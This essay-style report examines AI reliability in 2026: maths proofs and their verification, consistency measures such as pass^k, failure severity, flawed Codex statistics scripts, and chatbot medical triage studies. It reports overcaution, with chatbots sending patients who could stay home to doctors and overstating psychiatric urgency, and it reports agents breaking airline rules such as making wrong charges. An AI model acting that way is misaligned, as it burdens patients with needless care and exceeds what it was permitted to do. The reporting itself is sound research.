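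In September 2026, OpenAI used very large-scale search on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down after a finite time. According to an account that Willison reproduces, its agents sent one another 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, and translating the proof into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours. Across all the problems they attempted, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens, which Willison estimates would cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra.

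The next batch was far cheaper. On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds more results, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal frontier model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. They rate at least three as good enough to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

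The same analysis also shows how often the model failed, which is rarely reported. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372, of which 63 per cent were full solutions and another 27 per cent covered special cases. So the model fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems. That is a remarkably high rate for open research problems, and the other 94 per cent did little harm because a failed proof wastes only computing time. A doctor whose advice was right that rarely would be dangerous, even if the correct advice was brilliant.

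Selection has to catch failures before anyone relies on them, and even in mathematics it misses some. Only 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three within days and repaired another 14, although Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in frontier mathematics. A Lean proof can also be a valid proof of the wrong statement. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 formal files from OpenAI didn't state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. A correct proof may also not be new. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Erdős, and 14 of them were already in earlier papers.

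### New abilities or old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the ones it has. The odds formula seems to support the second view. The same multiplier that makes a one-in-10,000 outcome likely raises a one-in-a-trillion outcome to only about one in 45 million. In practice the limit is stricter, because a model that never produces a correct solution during training never earns the reward.

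Pass@k can test whether training has given a model new abilities. The trained model and its pretrained original each attempt the same problems a very large number of times. If the trained model solves problems that the original never does, training has added abilities; otherwise, it has only made existing ones more dependable.

But the test depends on how many failed attempts it takes to conclude that a model can "never" do something. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible sequence of tokens, including proofs that nobody has found. In that sense a pretrained model can already write anything that fits on a page, as can a program that picks tokens at random.

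If a proof takes 20 steps and a pretrained model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success at each step to 90 per cent, it will complete the proof about 12 per cent of the time. The practice has sharpened the model's existing skill at single steps, and it has also enabled the model to complete a whole proof, which it effectively couldn't do before. The second description is closer to what people usually mean when they say that a student has learned to do something.

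People also disagree about where the ideas in AI proofs come from. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved a 50-year-old problem in under an hour, the mathematician Thomas Bloom suspected that the proof was heavily influenced by earlier papers it didn't cite. According to The Decoder, his reason was that the model generally starts on a problem by finding and reading all the related papers. Bloom's criticism is partly about credit, but it also suggests that the model combined existing ideas more than it invented new ones.

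Human mathematicians also combine existing ideas, and finding a combination that specialists missed for 50 years is still top performance. The distinction between combining existing ideas and producing new ones matters more for predicting what models will do next. If models mostly recombine, they should do best where the necessary ideas are already published but nobody has had the patience or breadth of knowledge to combine them, and worse where a necessary idea is missing. The results of late 2026 involve some of the hardest problems in mathematics, so it is difficult to argue that recombination sets a low limit.

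### When checking is slow or unreliable

A system gains less from making many attempts when the check on them is weaker. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct and the checker always accepts correct work. If it also accepts one wrong attempt in a million, nearly everything that passes is right. If it accepts one wrong attempt in 100, only about 9 per cent of what passes is right, because wrong attempts far outnumber correct ones. Most professions would consider a reviewer careful if they let through one bad argument in 100. But if that reviewer checked a thousand plausible arguments that a system wrote overnight, with the same one-in-1,000 success rate, most of the arguments they approved would be bad.

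A perfect checker isn't always necessary. The OpenAI team behind the 2025 olympiad result used no formal proof tools. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team describes applying general reinforcement learning to tasks that are hard to verify. The model responded that it couldn't solve the sixth problem, although a plausible but wrong proof would have been easy to write.

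Hu and colleagues found signs that models can do some useful checking themselves. GPT-4.1 teams averaged 0.212 for creativity when their agents generated and rated ideas without discussing them, and 0.308 when the agents instead proposed one new idea at a time and compared it with the existing ones. The o3 model at its higher reasoning setting scored between 0.322 and 0.345 under every procedure, perhaps because it already compares alternatives while it reasons. These gains came on problems with no right answer, although human opinion remained the final measure.

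A model's skill at choosing what to work on is harder to check. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist has a definite calculation to do only after building a theory, asking a good question about it, and turning that question into something calculable. In their experience, agents asked to suggest new problems dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. The agents are also poor at switching from a problem that proves too hard to a simpler one that is equally interesting. This is the physicists' impression from their own work and conversations, which they can't quantify, and other researchers may have had better results.

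Even a proved theorem may matter little outside mathematics, and a proof checker doesn't test for that. The number of dimensions of the smallest shape in OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture has about ten billion billion digits, by an AI model's estimate that Huiberts cites. Practical software for linear programming also uses tricks that the conjecture doesn't cover. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers accepted it, but according to Novaknown nobody can explain why it works, so mathematicians don't yet have the understanding they usually want from a proof.

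Outside mathematics and software, testing an idea often means trying it in the world. Apple could find out whether people would buy a phone without keys only by making one and selling it, which took years and could not be repeated a thousand times with small variations. A company that asks a model for a strategy can try only one or two of its suggestions, and may never learn how the others would have turned out. The model's rare brilliant idea is then of little use unless someone can recognise it in advance, and the quality of its ordinary answers matters much more.

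## What does an average score hide?

An average score gives the share of tasks that a model gets right. It doesn't show whether the model fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones, and a harmless mistake lowers it as much as a disastrous one. Two models with equal scores can therefore differ greatly in how predictable and how harmful their failures are.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

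Suppose two models each score 60 per cent on a set of 100 tasks. The steady one solves the same 60 tasks on every attempt and fails the other 40. The erratic one has a 60 per cent chance of solving any given task each time it tries.

Repeating each task shows how consistently a model succeeds, which an average score can hide. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, while the stricter pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass^k is p^k.

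Over five attempts, the steady model scores 60 per cent on both pass@5 and pass^5. The erratic model scores 99 per cent on pass@5 but only 8 per cent on pass^5.

The erratic model is more useful when a reliable checker can pick out the correct attempts, as in mathematics. Without a checker, the steady model is safer because its users can learn which 40 tasks not to give it.

Real models vary in the same way. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts by each model at 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 completed 94 per cent of the tasks at least once but only 18 per cent every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58 per cent, but second on tasks completed in all 20 attempts (pass^20), with 47 per cent. If Astra had been equally likely to fail at every task, it would have completed about one task in 50,000 on all 20 attempts. It must therefore have been close to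 the steady model, nearly always completing some tasks and usually failing at others.

Models sometimes fail at tasks they are able to do. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), 12 models each attempted 73 aircraft emergency tasks three times in a simulated cockpit. In 31 per cent of model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. For ten of the 12 models, more than half the required steps missed in one attempt were completed in another attempt at the same task.

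An average score can hide how inconsistently an agent performs on the same task. When *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated agents' earlier tasks, some scores rose and others fell, so the average hardly changed. But of 24 tasks passed at least once in five repeats, only 12 were passed every time.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

The most detailed test of consistency on simple questions is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published in November. It has 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front aren't steaming. Others involve reversing a string of letters, following an arrow or noticing that a question has a false premise.

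The prompts come in 136 families, each with an original, called the seed, and three variants that change names, layout or wording but need the same skill. Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models, then calculated the chance that four attempts drawn from the six would all be correct. If a model was right five times out of six on a prompt, for example, only five of the 15 possible sets of four contain no error, so it scores one-third. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row across the family.

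The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single try. On the 16-answer measure they averaged 86 per cent, from 80.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. This drop is much smaller than independent errors would produce. If a model had a 97 per cent chance of being right on every prompt and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right only 61 per cent of the time (0.97^16). The table shows the same comparison for four of the models.

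| Model | One try | All four tries at one prompt | All 16 tries in a family | All 16, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 1% |

The actual figures are higher because failures cluster on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case. It got 97.5 per cent of prompts right on all four tries and 97.9 per cent on at least one, so its results were mixed on only 0.4 per cent of prompts. Asking it again would rarely correct a mistake. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never got right and half from prompts that it got right only sometimes.

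A model that failed one prompt in a family was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the other three, although all four needed the same skill. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four prompts had been unrelated, it would have passed 77.4 per cent of families, close to the 80.5 per cent it did pass. A model's result on one version of a question is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on the next version.

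Different models also tended to fail on the same prompt, so a second model is a poor safeguard against such errors. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three prompts had 11 failures in total.

About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Extra reasoning helped little with these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its 16-answer score from 55 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on visual ones. In another 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one it was given, much as models did with the altered riddles.

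Models would probably make fewer errors on ordinary easy questions than these figures suggest, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They filtered the variants in a similar way. However, 16 of the 18 models in the final results came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so the filter wasn't aimed at them.

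The results don't show that people are more reliable either. Four people answered each seed prompt once, without a calculator or other tools, and 90.8 per cent of their answers were right. That figure overstates human accuracy, because the researchers had removed every family whose seed fewer than three of the four could solve. The best models still did better on a single try. Nobody asked the same people to answer four variants four times each, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 per cent.

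On the full pool of candidate seeds, people were most accurate on pictures and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic tasks. The order was reversed for models. A person may therefore notice a model's mistake about a picture at a glance but be less help with a long calculation.

### Measuring reliability apart from ability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, including consistency. It draws these parts from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and introduces 12 measures to cover them.

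**Consistency** means an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task, using similar steps at a similar cost. **Robustness** means it still works when a tool fails, a database returns dates in a new format, or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". **Predictability** means its confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. **Safety** concerns how often the agent breaks a rule, for example by changing a booking without permission, and how much harm results.

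Predictability includes calibration and discrimination, which are easy to confuse. An agent that succeeds at 80 per cent of its tasks and always reports 80 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its success rate. But its confidence does not help a person decide which tasks to check. That requires discrimination, which means the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

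Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. They ran each task five times, then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate tool failures.

Over those two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy. The gains were moderate in customer service and almost absent on the research tasks. Agents often failed at tasks they had already solved, and they took similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Most models still performed well when a tool failed, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, while discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent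 as larger ones.

Part of the lag comes from how the researchers measure consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, the task's score for consistent outcomes is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that always fails. An agent that goes from always failing a task to succeeding four times in five therefore drops from 1 to 0.36, although most users would call that an improvement. The measure was deliberately designed this way so that it wouldn't simply repeat the accuracy figure. As a result, a model's consistency score can stagnate while the number of tasks it can be trusted with rises.

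Counting how often a model solves each case gives a better picture of progress than an average score. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, at finding the cause of faults in computer systems. Each model attempted every case three times. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol. But the share solved on some attempts and not others fell from between 32 and 36 per cent with Luna to 7 or 8 per cent with Sol. Sol's advantage was almost entirely that it solved cases more consistently.

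Newer models also did better than their predecessors on *Humanity's First Exam*. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right in 50 per cent of families, and Fable 5.2 in 74 per cent. GPT-6 Astra did so in 83 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 92 per cent. The questions are short, while an agent's job may take dozens of steps, so these results don't contradict Rabanser's on longer work. But they suggest that the plateau up to mid-2026 was not a fixed limit.

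Even a small error rate matters over many steps. If a 20-step job needs every step to succeed, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance, an agent will finish the job 82 per cent of the time. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying probabilities like this without evidence that the failures are independent, since copies of one model tend to fail together. Shared failures can raise the true success rate above this estimate when every step must succeed, but they make a backup less likely to catch the first agent's mistakes than independence would imply.

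### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because dangerous failures are rare and so barely change an average. If safety counted for a quarter of the total, a drop in an agent's safety score from 0.99 to 0.90 would lower its overall score by only about 0.02, and a modest gain in consistency could hide the change. The researchers instead treat safety as a limit that an agent must stay within, whatever its other scores.

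The safety score itself still involves an average. It is

1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

with severities of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 per cent of its tasks scores 0.99. An agent that commits a severe one in 1 per cent of its tasks also scores 0.99. On this scale, the worst possible violation counts for only four times as much as a trivial one, so the score would treat exposing a customer's private data as equal to four minor breaches.

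Recent models broke the rules less often in the airline tests, and most violations were mild or moderate. The most common were wrong charges and refunds. Another language model judged the violations, which adds some uncertainty. The 26 tasks, even with five runs of each, are too few to measure a failure that happens once in thousands of conversations.

### When one error outweighs hundreds of others

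Pan and colleagues use the same simple measure of risk, probability multiplied by severity. They point out that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures do little harm but a few are catastrophic. The average severity then depends mainly on the catastrophic failures.

This is why the more accurate of two medical tools did more harm in an earlier example. Suppose system A makes an error in 5 per cent of its tasks, and each error causes a loss of 1 unit. System B makes an error in only 1 per cent, but a tenth of its errors cause a loss of 1,000 units and the rest a loss of 1. The expected loss per task is 0.05 for A and 1.009 for B (0.009 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000), which is about 20 times as much. A trial can easily miss this difference, because B makes a 1,000-unit error in only about 1 in 1,000 tasks.

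B would still look better in most short trials. In a trial of 100 tasks, B has a 90 per cent chance of making no severe error, in which case a buyer would see about one small mistake from B and five from A. Even in a trial of 1,000 tasks, B has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding a severe error. Measuring the cost of mistakes instead of counting them doesn't solve this, because the most costly mistake may not appear in the sample.

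Few benchmarks grade how bad a wrong answer is, but *GDPval* (2025) did so for GPT-5. In it, experts compare a model's work with a professional's on the same task, and the headline result is the share of tasks on which the model wins or ties. For a sample of tasks that GPT-5 had lost, the researchers asked other experts how serious the failure was. The most common rating was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3 per cent that were catastrophic, a category that covered work such as a wrong diagnosis or advice that would cause physical harm. In 23 per cent of the ratings, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was the better of the two.

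If the catastrophic 3 per cent of failures each did 1,000 times as much harm as any other failure, they would account for about 97 per cent of the total harm. The exercise graded only GPT-5's losing work, so we can't tell whether the professionals' worst work was less harmful. GPT-5 was also more than a year old by late 2026.

### Twenty scripts for a statistics contest

In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) measured the size of a model's errors directly. They gave Codex 5.2, an OpenAI programming model, the instructions from a 2016 contest for statisticians and collected 20 separate scripts.

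Contestants had to estimate the effect of a treatment from data in which it had not been assigned at random. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, those patients may do worse than the others even though the drug helps. A good method has to correct for such differences. The organisers took 58 real characteristics of participants in a study of pregnancy, then simulated who received the treatment and how each participant fared, so they knew the true effect. Without seeing any of the 7,700 datasets, each contestant had to write one program that would analyse them all.

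Perrett and colleagues divided each error by the standard deviation of the outcome in that dataset, to make results on different scales comparable. They then calculated the root mean square by squaring the errors, averaging them and taking the square root. On this scale, statisticians usually call an effect of 0.8 large, so an error of that size would make a useless treatment look very effective.

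Three of the 20 scripts crashed. Eight had errors similar to those of the middle-ranking human entries, but none matched the best. Four did worse. The other five had errors of about 3; 1,160; 2,573; 112 billion; and 219 billion standard deviations. The human entries differed very little, with a standard deviation of 0.029.

No single figure describes these scripts well. A test only of whether the program ran would give Codex a score of 85 per cent. The average error of the 17 working scripts was about 19 billion standard deviations, which was not close to the error of any one script. Even an apparently good result could be meaningless. The script with the largest error produced 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the true effect about as often as they should, but only because the intervals were, on average, more than 65 billion standard deviations wide.

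The root mean square also hides how errors are spread across datasets. One dataset with an error of 19 trillion standard deviations would give a script an overall error of 219 billion, even if it had done well on the other 7,699. It is unclear from the published figures whether the worst scripts failed on nearly every dataset or only a handful. Either would be unacceptable in an automatic system, but they need different fixes.

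The eight better scripts all used a package that statisticians had written for this kind of problem. Most of the bad ones tried to program a weighting method from scratch. That method estimates each person's probability *p* of receiving the treatment and gives some people a weight of p/(1 − p). The weight is 1 when *p* is 0.5, 99 when *p* is 0.99, and about a million when *p* is 0.999999, so one person can outweigh everyone else combined.

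A common precaution is to treat any probability above 0.99 as 0.99. The two worst scripts omitted this limit and also used the wrong formula. Four of the working scripts included it, and none of them had an error much above 3. The scripts with poor estimates differed from those with absurd ones by several lines of code, and a reader who didn't know the method could easily have missed the difference. Many of the scripts also treated the relationships in the data as linear, although according to the instructions they would depart from linearity to varying degrees.

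### How much the contest shows

The experiment covers one model, one prompt and one kind of task, and stronger models had replaced Codex 5.2 by late 2026. The rates are also uncertain, since five disasters in 20 scripts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in ten to one in two.

Whether the model could test its work matters more. Perrett and colleagues describe asking Codex for a script and then running it themselves, but they mention no step in which Codex ran its own code. A trial on made-up data would probably have exposed the crashes and the estimates in the billions. GPT-5.4 became far better at programming in obscure languages once it could run its own programs. But a trial run might not expose subtler faults. Even the eight better scripts produced confidence intervals that missed the true effect too often, and noticing that requires a person or model to think of checking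 many simulated datasets.

The human entries had advantages of their own. Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference*, explain that contestants submitted methods they knew well and wanted to see succeed. They had no public leaderboard and couldn't resubmit, but they could test their programs on their own data. Each team chose which version to submit, while Perrett's comparison includes every draft Codex wrote. If Codex had written 20 drafts, tested them on simulated data and submitted the best, it would probably have finished in the middle of the field. That would be closer to pass@20, while the published comparison is closer to what someone gets by asking once and trusting the result.

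Contamination is less of a worry here. Perrett and colleagues argue that the contest was unlikely to be in the model's training data because contestants kept their code private. But Dorie and colleagues had published the code for generating the datasets and scoring the entries, along with a paper on which methods did best. Exposure to this material should have helped Codex, so it can't explain the poor results. None of the 20 scripts used Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that has repeatedly done well on such problems.

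Perrett and colleagues reject the objection that a better prompt would have produced better scripts, because writing a better prompt takes the expertise that the model is supposed to replace. This is a fair reply to claims that a model can stand in for an expert. It is a less convincing argument against using a model, since a statistician could tell Codex in a couple of sentences to use the package and test its code.

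### Different answers without a mistake

Agents that can run their code still disagree, but their disagreements look very different. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) gave 150 agents built on two Claude models the same ten years of stock-market records and asked each to test six hypotheses. The agents wrote programs, ran them on the records and reported their estimates.

The agents' answers varied mainly because they made different reasonable choices. The middle half of their estimates of annual growth in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points. Almost all of that spread arose because some agents measured volume in dollars and others in shares, which can grow at different rates when prices change. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. Nobody knows the correct answers to the six hypotheses, so the study can't rule out errors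 that the agents shared. But it shows that a large spread needn't mean that any agent is faulty.

The agents also considered fewer approaches than human researchers had in a similar earlier study, which fits the general finding that models' answers vary less than people's. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of their estimates. When Gao and Xiao showed the agents the five highest-rated reports, the estimates moved much closer together, but mostly because the agents copied what they had read, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

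Someone who runs one agent once may not see the choice between dollars and shares. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found across three datasets that separate runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether the evidence supported a hypothesis. An agent may report "supported" after a competent analysis when another, equally competent analysis would have led to the opposite conclusion.

Gao and Xiao's remedy is to have agents list the reasonable choices, discard the invalid ones and run every remaining combination. They tried this on ten published studies by human researchers, at a cost of tens of dollars each. Most estimates had the same direction as the published result, but many were no longer statistically significant. Five of the ten papers had called a result robust when their own data didn't support that claim.

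## What happens in medicine when a case is unusual or urgent?

Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain mainly needs to know whether to call an ambulance, book an appointment or stay at home. Doctors and nurses call this decision triage. In tests from 2026, chatbots recognised most emergencies but missed some, including worsening asthma attacks, which are common and well known. On harder questions that family doctors had sent to specialists, most of the models' severe errors were omissions.

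### What ChatGPT Health told patients in an emergency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and described the test in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood test results and vital signs.

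They gave the chatbot 16 versions of each of the resulting 60 vignettes (short case descriptions), for a total of 960 messages. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made care hard to get. For each message, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

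Three physicians set the right answers from clinical guidelines, accepting either of two neighbouring levels of urgency in half of the vignettes. In the other half, which had a single right answer, ChatGPT Health did best at the middle levels. It was right for 93 per cent of the patients who needed a doctor within weeks and 77 per cent of those who needed one within two days, but for only 35 per cent of the patients who could safely stay at home and 48 per cent of the emergencies. It told the other 52 per cent of emergency patients (33 of 64) to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It advised 65 per cent of the stay-at-home patients (83 of 128) to seek care they didn't need, usually a routine appointment, and sent none of them to the emergency department.

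All 64 responses to emergency cases involved one of two illnesses. In one scenario, a 36-year-old with asthma had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The version with test results showed carbon dioxide building up in the blood, which can mean breathing is starting to fail. ChatGPT Health described this as an early warning sign, but noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within two days. It gave that advice in 28 of the 32 asthma responses.

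The other illness was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The chatbot sent 27 of 32 of these patients to the emergency department, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. All five errors came in the version with laboratory results. These figures contradict a report by Healthcare Brew (2026) that the chatbot didn't tell these patients to go to hospital.

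ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis, and a tear in the wall of the aorta. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. The asthma case fits that conclusion, since the patient was not yet in obvious distress, but two illnesses are too few to establish a general rule.

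The team ran the textbook cases after a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, according to the journal's published *Peer Review File*. Pooling the two sets lowers the share of missed emergencies from 52 to 17 per cent (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot misses emergencies in ordinary use, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers chose. OpenAI may also have changed the model in the two and a half weeks between the tests.

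The same referee objected that 960 responses made the test look larger than it was. Changing a patient's race or insurance rarely changed the advice, so using 16 versions of one asthma case was closer to asking one question 16 times than to testing 16 patients. In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, however, the advice changed in 13 per cent of responses when friends or relatives offered reassurance, compared with 3 per cent when they didn't, though the new advice was nearly always acceptable too.

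The most erratic results concerned suicide. ChatGPT can display a banner with a crisis line number. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the researchers added normal blood results to the same message. It appeared at least once in only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. The banner is a feature of the platform, so these failures may come from a separate filter rather than the model's assessment of the patient.

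### Did scarce training data cause the pattern?

A chatbot that does best on moderately urgent cases, and rates the most and least urgent ones as closer to the middle, looks like an averaging machine. One referee made this argument, attributing the missed emergencies to training text with too few cases at the clinical extremes. Ramaswamy and colleagues added this to the paper as a possible explanation, but neither they nor the referee had measured how often such cases appear in the training data.

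The study's own results give reasons to doubt this explanation. A stroke is as urgent as an asthma attack that needs hospital care, yet the chatbot recognised every stroke. Asthma is also a common illness with an enormous literature. If a shortage of text matters here, it is probably a shortage of text about patients who look fairly well but are getting worse.

In mild cases, missing information explains much of the excess caution. ChatGPT Health sent 95 per cent of the stay-at-home patients to a doctor when it had only their symptoms, compared with 34 per cent when it also had their test results. For example, it told a patient with a sore throat to stay at home every time the message included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection. Without the test result, it usually advised seeing a doctor within two days, partly to check for strep. The researchers counted that advice as an error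 because they used staying at home as the right answer both with and without the test result.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite pattern in psychiatric cases. The study tested chatbots including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 vignettes, using a similar four-level scale. Each chatbot received all the facts it needed in one long message.

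| Right level of care | ChatGPT Health, mostly physical illness | 15 chatbots, psychiatric cases |
|---|---|---|
| Home or routine care | 35% | 46% |
| Within weeks (psychiatric cases: within one week) | 93% | 20% |
| Within 24–48 hours | 77% | 52% |
| Emergency | 48% | 94% |

When the chatbots in the psychiatric study made errors, they overstated the urgency 97 per cent of the time. They missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5 per cent, and in each of those cases advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They reported high confidence in all 23 answers. Their low score for patients who needed care within a week partly reflects unclear cases, since clinicians also agreed with one another less often at the two middle levels of urgency.

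The chatbots generally ranked the psychiatric patients in the right order of urgency, but they set the thresholds for urgent care too low. Those that missed fewer emergencies also raised more false alarms. The right threshold depends partly on how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless visit. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite work in which changing the relative weight of these two errors changed the advice but not the underlying predictions.

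They suggest that the excess urgency may come from training text full of stories about mental health crises, or from post-training that rewards caution. The ChatGPT Health study instead attributes missed emergencies to too little training text about extremes. Both explanations could be right, since the illnesses and models differed. But if models tended toward the middle of every scale, the psychiatric results should have looked more like ChatGPT Health's.

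### How much depended on the way the question was asked

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower disputed the ChatGPT Health study's design, telling Healthcare Brew that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of real-world performance. The study's prompt did make the conversations unusual by requiring the chatbot to use only the information in the message and choose a letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask questions first.

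In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much these instructions mattered. They gave the 60 vignettes, without the variations in race and other details, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI didn't offer it in Australia, where they were working.

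With the original prompt, the six models missed 17 per cent of the emergencies. All of these errors were in the asthma case without test results. When the researchers rewrote the messages as a patient might write them and let the models answer in prose, the figure rose to 50 per cent. When they kept the rewritten messages but asked for a single-letter answer, it fell to 21 per cent.

In every prose answer counted as a missed emergency, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, often adding that the patient should go to the emergency department if a symptom got worse or a home test was abnormal. The four-level scale has no level for such advice. The two other language models that graded the answers had to choose between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now", and they chose the first. Much of the difference between 21 and 50 per cent may therefore come from grading, although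 the models could also have given different advice when they had to pick a letter.

The right answer for the asthma patient is also disputed. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for someone who could still speak in full sentences. The original team wrote that no experienced clinician would delay. One reviewer's opinion doesn't outweigh a guideline-based judgement by three physicians, but the disagreement matters because asthma accounted for 85 per cent of the emergencies ChatGPT Health missed.

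These results support OpenAI's complaint about the format but don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe in normal use. In an earlier version of the replication, the researchers argued that natural conversation restores the models' performance. They withdrew that claim after the larger test, in which patient-style messages with prose answers scored slightly worse overall than the original prompt (78.7 against 81.8 per cent). Ramaswamy and colleagues also point to studies in which real users left out symptoms and misapplied correct advice, so ordinary conversations could go worse than the test.

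The choice of model matters as well. The study log for ChatGPT Health lists a version of GPT-5 mini, which is smaller than most of the models in the replication. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool for physicians, missed 12.5 per cent of the emergencies in the same vignettes. Ranji wrote in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that human clinicians are still better than AI at real-world triage. The original study and the replication cannot confirm this, because neither had doctors answer the same messages under the same conditions.

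### When the right response is a question

A patient who writes only "I feel dizzy" may have skipped lunch or be having a stroke. A triage nurse would ask whether one side of the body feels weak before deciding what to do. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested whether models do the same. It used 500 cases, drawn from real medical conversations and written consultations, that reveal the facts in up to three stages. At each stage, the right response was to ask for more information, suggest care at home, recommend a routine visit or recommend urgent care.

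Eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were best at recognising urgent cases. With no special instructions, they recommended urgent care in 73 per cent of the cases that needed it, and in 76 per cent when the prompt asked them to be brief, safe and focused on action. When they should have asked a question, they did so as their main response only 19 per cent of the time, or 34 per cent with that prompt. Most often they recommended a routine visit instead.

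The short prompt changed which mistakes the models made. GPT-5.5's rate of missed urgent cases fell from 16 to 10 per cent. But among patients who needed either home care or a further question, the share it told to seek professional care rose from 43 to 57 per cent.

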